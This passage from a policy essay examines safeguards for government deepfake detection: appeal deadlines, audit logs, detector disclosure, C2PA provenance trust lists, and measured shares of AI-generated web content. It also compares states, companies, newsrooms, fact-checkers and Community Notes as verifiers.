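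Two precedents suggest that access to such records matters. In France, an official appointed by the data-protection authority used to review police orders to remove terrorist content. In 2017 the police ordered activist websites to delete posts claiming responsibility for arson attacks. The reviewer considered the orders unlawful, took the police to court and won in February 2019. The websites' readers could not have brought the case, because they had no access to the orders. However, the ruling came more than a year after the orders, too late to matter much. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six failed basic requirements. The auditors could inspect the systems from the inside, which outside researchers can rarely do.

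A log also records who posted something the state found suspicious. Researchers should therefore see codes in place of names, and the agency should delete the names once the time for appeals and audits has passed. The log cannot show searches that an official runs on a separate copy of the software.

### Appeals in time and equal rules for the state

An appeal decided after the vote is of little use. The agency should have to notify whoever posted the clip, and an independent panel should have to decide any appeal within, for example, 24 hours. If the agency cannot justify its finding by then, the finding should lapse. Taiwan's Article 51-3 gives the platform a deadline but gives the person who posted the clip no appeal, though they might be able to sue.

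Courts can work this quickly. Polish election law gives judges 24 hours to rule on a complaint about untrue campaign material. But in *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish courts had violated a candidate's freedom of expression, partly because they had been too quick to treat critical statements in an election booklet as lies. A short deadline is safer when the question is only whether a file is synthetic, since the panel can examine the original recording. A forger can exploit the deadline by filing dozens of appeals on the last day, so the panel needs enough staff for election weeks.

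The same rules should apply to ministers and state broadcasters, who also publish altered images. In January 2026 the White House shared a photograph of an arrested activist that somebody had edited to make her appear to be crying, according to Newswav's *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire*. A detection agency that exempted official accounts would not have tested it. Anyone should therefore be able to request a test of an official's post, with the same deadline and the same requirement to publish the result.

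Auditors need tests to detect exemptions that are not written into law. An auditor can submit the same clip from a state broadcaster's account and an independent channel's account, then compare the scores, thresholds and consequences. Officials who recognise the auditor's accounts could treat them fairly while still favouring the broadcaster in real cases, so the auditor should also check a random sample of real decisions in the log.

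### How much of a detector to publish

These safeguards require outsiders to learn a good deal about the detector, and forgers can learn the same things. Suppose a forger's clip scores 0.91 and the detector flags anything above 0.8. If the forger can submit the clip as often as they like and see each score, they can blur a cheek or add noise, keep the changes that lower the score, and repeat until the clip passes. A forger with a copy of the software can calculate which changes will lower the score fastest instead of guessing.

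Keeping a detector secret only slows forgers down. They can practise on public detectors that have learned similar patterns, and copies of secret software can leak. Secrecy also makes it very hard for an accused person to challenge a score. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) separates the question of who should get access from the question of what kind of access they should have. It concludes that no single organisation can really control access, and it warns that restrictions designed in wealthy countries could leave people in poorer ones without any detection tools.

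One compromise is to give different people different levels of access. The public might get a yes or no answer and a limited number of checks, while vetted journalists get scores and independent laboratories get the software itself. The EU's code of practice already gives journalists, researchers and regulators more generous use of companies' detectors than it requires for the public. WITNESS's *Reality Check* describes a regional response force that WITNESS set up in Brazil, where a general election was due in October 2026, to connect fact-checkers with forensic experts. Fact-checkers can then get a competent second opinion without the tools being published. But if a ministry decides who counts as a journalist, it can leave out the newspapers most likely to find mistakes, so universities or press associations should do the vetting instead.

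Independent test sets are the other main compromise, because they can measure how often a detector fails without revealing to forgers how it works. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS created one with more than 50,000 items, including about 40,000 deepfake audio clips. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) argues that such sets need authentic material as well as deliberately disguised fakes, for instance ones with lowered resolution or added noise. A good score proves little if developers have trained their software on the test files, so the tester should keep some files secret. NIST has used this approach for face recognition. In 2019 it ran 189 algorithms on its own images and published the results by name. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, which customers could not easily have discovered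 for themselves.

Watermarks ease the dispute somewhat, because a positive reading is strong evidence that anyone with access to the detection tool can check. In 2026 the British charity Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* reported finding the SynthID watermark in both the picture and the sound of a street interview. However, a public detection tool also lets forgers test whether they have removed the watermark.

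Test sets and vetted access are enough when the agency only applies a label it can withdraw, but when the state wants to fine somebody, the defendant should also be able to have an independent expert examine the software in confidence. If the agency refuses, the court should ignore the score. The Beijing Internet Court applied a similar rule to a private platform in Tang's case. This rule might occasionally force a government to drop a good case to protect its detector, but the government could still use other evidence, such as payments or the forger's original files.

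### A genuine protest video two days before a vote

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on the Friday before a Sunday election, a woman posts a genuine phone recording of a police officer beating a protester in the dark. The detector gives the video a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.8. The table shows what would happen to the video in a system with no safeguards and in one with all of them.

| Time | No safeguards | All the safeguards |
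|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9.10 a.m. | Software that scans for police uniforms finds and flags the video | Nobody has asked for a test, so the state does nothing |
| Friday, 9.30 a.m. | The ministry orders the platform to delete the video and every copy | The video stays online |
| Friday, noon | A minister calls the beating a fabrication | The police ask the agency to test the video, and the log records who asked |
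| Friday, 4 p.m. | The woman receives a fine and learns that she can appeal to the ministry within 30 days | The agency wrongly finds that the video is probably AI-generated, publishes its reasons and notifies her. The platform adds a notice |
| Friday evening | Newspapers cannot show the video | She appeals and sends in the original file. A bystander posts the same scene from another angle |
| Saturday, 4 p.m. | The video is still missing | The independent panel rejects the finding, and the platform sends a correction to everyone who saw the notice |
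| Sunday | People vote without seeing the video | People vote with the video and the correction online |

Published error rates would have helped voters even before the appeal. Suppose half of the clips people submit are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 20% of genuine recordings made in the dark. Of every 100 clips, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 10, so almost one flag in five would be wrong. A newspaper could have reported that on the Friday afternoon.

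The safeguards do not prevent all the harm. The video carries a false notice for 24 hours, and some people who see the notice will miss or disbelieve the correction. Metodo Viral's *AI-fueled disinformation* describes a video from Iran of a protester sitting in the road as armed police advanced. Supporters of the government dismissed it even though *The New York Times* had confirmed that it was real. Chandra's *Israel-Iran-US Conflict* (2026) reports a webinar at which the managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM said that the public had not believed three forensically verified videos in which Israel's prime minister showed that he was alive. That is probably an exaggeration, but the problem is common. WITNESS found that somebody had falsely called authentic media AI-generated in about a third of the cases its experts analysed. An agency that wrongly labels authentic media gives such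 claims official support, so it should publish nothing when the evidence is weak and the vote is close.

Under these safeguards, a forged video also stays online with a notice until people vote. That seems acceptable for a video that accuses the police, since deletion would let the state hide evidence against itself. The case for removal is stronger for a clip in which a candidate appears to withdraw from the race, as happened in Ireland in 2025, a few days before a presidential election. The candidate can settle the matter with one public statement, so a judge can quickly order the clip's removal without depriving voters of true information.

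Taiwan's procedure would work poorly in both situations. No candidate appears in the protest video, so nobody could ask the police to test it under Article 51-3, though prosecutors could still step in. A candidate who found a fake withdrawal on the Friday would need a police examination before asking the platform to act, and the platform would then have two days to respond, by which time people would have voted.

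### What a new government can undo

A new minister could quickly reverse some of these safeguards. An agency that publishes its error rates only as a matter of policy can stop, and it can change a secret threshold without telling anybody. Rules in a decree last a little longer, but a government can change them with another decree, as France did with Viginum's limits on data collection. A statute is harder to change because the government needs a majority in parliament and has to debate the change in public, though most new governments have a majority.

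An oversight body can also stop working while it still exists in law. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it with too few members to take formal decisions. The same could happen to an appeals panel or an audit office. Long fixed terms and appointments shared between several institutions would slow this down, but they cannot protect members from a government that ignores the law.

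Writing an agency into the constitution gives it stronger protection, whether the agency is good or bad. Hungary's parliament had to amend the constitution in 2026 before it could abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office. Constitutions are therefore better used to protect rights, such as the right to appeal to an independent court, than to protect agencies.

The hardest safeguard to reverse is never building a mass scanning system. A government that inherits a national scanner only has to change the list of words and faces it searches for, while one that inherits a laboratory for submitted files must find money, sign contracts, hire engineers and get data from platforms before it can search the whole country's posts, which takes months and is difficult to hide. Deleting old data is also hard to reverse, since no successor can misuse deleted records. Published test results last too, because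 foreign universities and newspapers can keep copies.

Political competition can protect safeguards too. Before a British by-election in June 2026, people most often reported seeing deepfakes of Labour and Reform leaders, according to polling that Cooke (2026) describes. The governing party and one of its main rivals therefore both had reasons to want a working detector that the other could not control. A party that expects to lose power some day has a reason to keep limits on a system that its opponents will inherit, but this reason is absent if the party does not intend to lose power.

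An expiry date on the law behind a detection system forces a new public debate. If the law ends after three years, for example, the government has to win another vote to keep it, and critics know when to prepare. The best evidence comes from American surveillance law. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The section was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection. In 2020 Congress let it lapse. But legislators can renew a power almost by habit. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreigners' communications, was also meant to be temporary, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date works best if the law also requires an independent report on errors and appeals several months before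 the vote, and requires officials to shut the software down when the law expires.

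## Who certifies what is real when most media is synthetic

Even a detection agency with every safeguard could find that its main question, whether AI made a file, matters less each year. If AI made or altered most of what people see, few would be surprised to learn that it made a particular file. People would care more about which recordings are genuine and who can vouch for them.

### How much is synthetic now

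A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Researchers have measured much lower shares, which depend heavily on what each study counted.

The most careful estimate for text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran one or two detectors on each of 5.1 million webpages collected between 2019 and 2026. They used pages from before 2022, when AI had written very little, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and texts of known origin to measure how much AI text the detectors miss. After correcting for both errors, they estimated that 24% of webpages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, up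 from less than five a year in the two years before. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, many of which belong to small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages that the Pew Research Center sampled in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the gap. Both totals also include many old pages. Among the Pew pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

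AI text is most common in new articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, used three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and found that about half of those published since early 2025 were mostly written by AI. That share has stopped growing, but AI's share of the whole web can keep rising for years as new pages accumulate. Graphite also found that these articles rarely appear in Google's results, so AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published.

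The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that AI wrote about a quarter of social media posts longer than 250 words, and 41% of those on LinkedIn. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, the figures come from Pangram, a detection company that analysed posts seen by users of its browser extension who had agreed to share their data. People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds.

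Images and video are harder to count. AI generated about 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 American presidential election. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that specialised services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. They measured the output of two services and took the rest from companies' own figures. Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion. Many of these videos may never appear online.

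For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing staff opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos as low-quality AI content, compared with 104 of 500 on YouTube Shorts. Kapwing sells video tools and tested only one account on each service, so the figures are only a rough guide. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 400 posts from searches for words such as "flood" and "war" on four platforms. They classed 43 (11%) as deepfakes in the EU's broad sense, counting only clear cases.

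Synthetic content therefore seems to make up most of a new TikTok user's feed and about half of new English-language articles, but not most of the web or most footage of public events. But its share is growing fast enough that governments should consider how useful an "AI" label will be if most other media becomes synthetic too.

### What a label tells people when most content has one

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 videos are synthetic, and that 5% of both synthetic and genuine videos mislead people. An "AI-generated" label would not help people find the 50 misleading videos, because labelled and unlabelled videos would be equally likely to mislead. Even if synthetic videos misled people twice as often as genuine ones, the label would be a weak warning, and it would appear on 90% of videos.

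Most misleading posts don't use AI. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes samples of posts that professional fact-checkers judged in four EU countries in October 2025. AI images or video appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 4.4% of those on X. Across all the platforms in the study, only 16.5% of the misleading posts with AI content had a visible label.

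Experiments show that labels also change what people believe about true content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But participants also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim.

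Warnings about false content on some posts can make posts without warnings seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work that found this effect even when researchers explained to participants how the warnings worked.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled text article on a representative sample of British adults. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Some earlier experiments had found that labels had no significant effect on credibility.

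In a study described in the same 2026 review, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Airbnb profiles are very different from war footage, but readers who expect AI everywhere may likewise stop reacting to the label.

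If most media is synthetic, certifying genuine recordings would be more useful than labelling AI-generated ones. People would also have better reasons to cooperate, since reporters want viewers to know that their footage is real, while forgers want to remove AI labels. But forgers would want certificates too, so much depends on who issues them.

### The benefit of calling a real recording fake

Genuine recordings also need certifying because people can falsely call them deepfakes. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured how much politicians gain from such claims in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about an embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who were no longer active. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either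 stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

When a politician falsely claimed that a written story was fake, support for the politician rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read the claim. Even supporters of the other party became more lenient. When the story was a video, the claim mostly did not raise support. The only gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, came in November 2022 when the politician blamed opponents.

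Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Part of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary lying, which worked long before deepfakes. The experiments ended in November 2022, and people have since seen far more convincing AI video, so the video results are probably too reassuring now.

A case from Sudan is more encouraging. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that his claim fooled fewer people than an actual deepfake did. But a false denial can help the person making it even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses a military commander who tells the International Criminal Court that somebody cloned the voice giving an unlawful order. Even if the judges reject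 this claim, it can delay the trial and lead to expensive disputes between experts. A signature added at the moment of recording could shorten such disputes.

### How C2PA certifies a recording

C2PA, the industry standard for signed provenance metadata, could supply that signature. The camera signs a record containing a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the picture. It also attaches a certificate, in which a company known as a certificate authority confirms whose product holds the signing key. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the camera or editing software can also send a hash to a time-stamping service, which signs it. People can then still verify the picture after the certificate expires.

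Software that checks the signature also checks whether the certificate authority is on the C2PA Trust List. If it is not, the software can confirm that somebody signed the file but not that the signer is trustworthy. Anyone can create a key and sign a forgery, so trust in a signature depends largely on the list.

The C2PA coalition decides who is on its trust list, which C2PA (2025) compares to the lists that web browsers use to recognise secure websites. The coalition set up the list in January 2024 and maintained it internally and unofficially until a formal conformance programme took over. The programme requires camera and software makers to pass a conformance and security evaluation before they can obtain a certificate. However, Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that applicants in the first phase only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits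 would have delayed the launch. The certificate authorities include commercial firms such as DigiCert (2025), which also secures websites.

News publishers can join a separate list run by the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The *Origin Verified News Publishers List* includes Agence France-Presse (AFP), France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Their certificates identify the publisher, so a viewer can check that a clip with AFP's name on it came from AFP.

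In September 2025, a signing flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera allowed people to attach valid records to forged images. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* attributes this to a failure in how the camera handled its keys. The affected certificates then lost their trusted status. ImgKey's *C2PA Trust List* explains that signatures under such a certificate remain mathematically valid but are no longer trusted, so honest photographers also lose their certification.

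### How a state could use the list

A government could stop a newspaper's pictures from being recognised as trusted by removing the paper's certificate from the list. It could do this at home without controlling C2PA, by requiring every phone and app sold in the country to use a national list. Governments have already tried to control the similar lists in web browsers. In 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told users in the capital to install a government certificate that would let the state read encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple later blocked it. In 2022 Russia created its own certificate authority after foreign ones stopped serving sanctioned organisations, and it recommended browsers that accept its certificates.

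With a national list for media, a ministry could approve the state broadcaster and refuse independent outlets. Viewers would then see a mark of trust on the ministry's staged footage and none on an independent reporter's genuine video, without the state having to delete anything. The harm would be much greater if the law made platforms hide uncertified recordings, and such a law will look more reasonable as synthetic content spreads. It would also silence witnesses whose phones are too cheap or old to sign recordings. Software abroad would still use C2PA's list, so viewers there could at least notice the difference.

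Signatures could also identify a source. Suppose a phone uses the same certificate for every photo and video, and its owner has posted signed holiday photographs under her own name. If she anonymously publishes a video of police beating a protester, investigators can identify her by matching the certificates. China's numbered labels allow a similar search for whoever generated a synthetic file, but matching camera certificates would expose people who record real events.

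Google's Pixel 10 phones sign each picture with a new key and certificate, so outsiders cannot use the signatures to link two pictures. A government could still ban phones with this protection or demand the certificate issuer's records. A newspaper can also protect a source by checking the original file, removing its provenance record and publishing a copy under the newspaper's own signature, but readers then have to trust the newspaper.

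### Who could do the verifying

A state has the widest reach of any certifier because it can force platforms to carry its verdicts. It also has the worst conflict of interest when a recording shows its own officials. There is little evidence that state detection is accurate, since neither Russia nor China publishes its system's error rates. A state is much better placed to certify its own documents. If a ministry signs its decrees, anyone can recognise a forged one, and the signature gives the ministry no power over other people's speech.

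AI companies know what their own tools produce and can mark it on a large scale. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) reports that Google had watermarked more than 10 billion items by May 2025. The table shows the main public detectors and is based largely on a review by EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service.

| Detector | What it can recognise | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
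| Google SynthID Detector | Marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image |
| OpenAI's verification tool | Images and sound from OpenAI's tools | Could not check video in summer 2026 |
| Meta's detector | Content with Meta's own watermark | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok's detector | Images and video from ByteDance's tools | Can fail if a file loses its metadata or its watermark is damaged |
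| Nvidia Synthetic Video Detector | Traces of AI in video from many models | Gave mixed results in the EBU's trial |

The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they profit from synthetic content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which AI labels reduced engagement, which gives platforms and creators a reason to leave them off. In their audit, only 14 of the 43 deepfakes found through searches about public events had a platform's AI label. When they uploaded 59 files from ten popular AI tools, the platforms labelled 36. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. Platforms also stripped most of the original provenance signals, which makes it harder for the next platform to identify the files as AI-generated.

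Labelling results can change within months. In a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. A few months later, YouTube did not label a video made with an OpenAI model that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

News organisations can check a story in ways a detector cannot, such as calling witnesses and sending a reporter. Competitors and readers punish their mistakes, though this works badly where the state owns most of the media. Their own editing can also mislead. In November 2025 the BBC's director-general resigned after criticism of a documentary that had spliced together two parts of a Donald Trump speech delivered almost an hour apart. The BBC helped to found C2PA, and its signature on that programme would still have been valid. News organisations publish corrections but seldom measure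 how often they make errors.

Independent fact-checkers specialise in this work, and there is some evidence that it helps. In a further experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain from falsely calling a story fake. Fact-checkers also tend to agree with each other. In 2023, Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared 749 claims checked by both the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and found only one pair of contradictory verdicts. Agreement does not prove accuracy, and the political scientist Chloe Lim found in 2018 that fact-checkers agreed much less about half-truths than about outright falsehoods. Their main weaknesses are that a check can take days and that many organisations depend on funding from platforms or governments, which can end quickly, as Meta's American programme did in 2025.

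Community Notes, the system on X, lets volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. It does not simply publish the most popular ones. The software predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software infers this scale from past ratings, and it roughly matches left and right in American politics. If only one side likes a note, *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for the good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note normally appears when *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4, so it needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

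In 2024, medical researchers reviewed 205 published notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found that 97.5% were accurate. Notes can also correct false captions on genuine footage. But the rule blocks many good notes on divisive subjects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of them, X did not show the note to all users. X's owner, Elon Musk, can also change the system. In February 2025 he said governments and traditional media were gaming it and promised a fix. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders have a good chance of noticing changes.

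### One verifier or several

The case for having several verifiers depends on their being independent. If three verifiers each get 10% of cases wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. A government that wanted a false verdict would also have to win over two of them. In practice, their mistakes are often related. OpenAI and Google use the same watermark, so a forger who removes it defeats both companies' checks, and newsrooms may rely on the same commercial detectors as fact-checkers.

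The case against is that conflicting verdicts may lead people to trust nobody, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine video. Detection software does produce such conflicts. The Pew Research Center ran 62,370 webpages through two detectors from the same company, and they agreed on 96%, but most of those were pages that neither detector flagged. Adjusted for chance, their agreement scored 0.61 out of 1. The two figures imply that when at least one detector flagged a page, the other disagreed about half the time.

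Such conflicts may not destroy trust. In four of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a politician's false claim that a story was fake did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. But participants saw only one or two such claims, and a constant stream might reduce it.

Many apparent conflicts between verifiers arise because they answer different questions. Google's detector may find no watermark in a clip, a forensic laboratory may conclude that AI probably made it, and a newspaper may confirm that the event in the clip happened. All three can be right. If each verifier publishes what it checked, and not just "real" or "fake", readers will see fewer contradictions.

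A single official verifier avoids visible disagreement but leaves nobody with the standing to correct it. In March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children, and news agencies distributed it worldwide. Within hours AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images withdrew it because it had been edited. The agencies are competitors and had nothing to gain from embarrassing the palace, so their agreement was convincing.

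Additional verifiers help only if they are independent. Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network, for example, does not act as a check on the Russian state. Readers therefore need to know who funds each verifier and who can overrule it.

On balance, several independent verifiers are safer than one, mainly because a government would find it harder to control them all. Their verdicts will sometimes conflict, which will confuse the public and benefit forgers and dishonest politicians. But a platform or a judge can treat the disagreement as a reason to leave a disputed recording online. If a ministry issues the only verdict, a genuine recording that it calls fake has no such protection.
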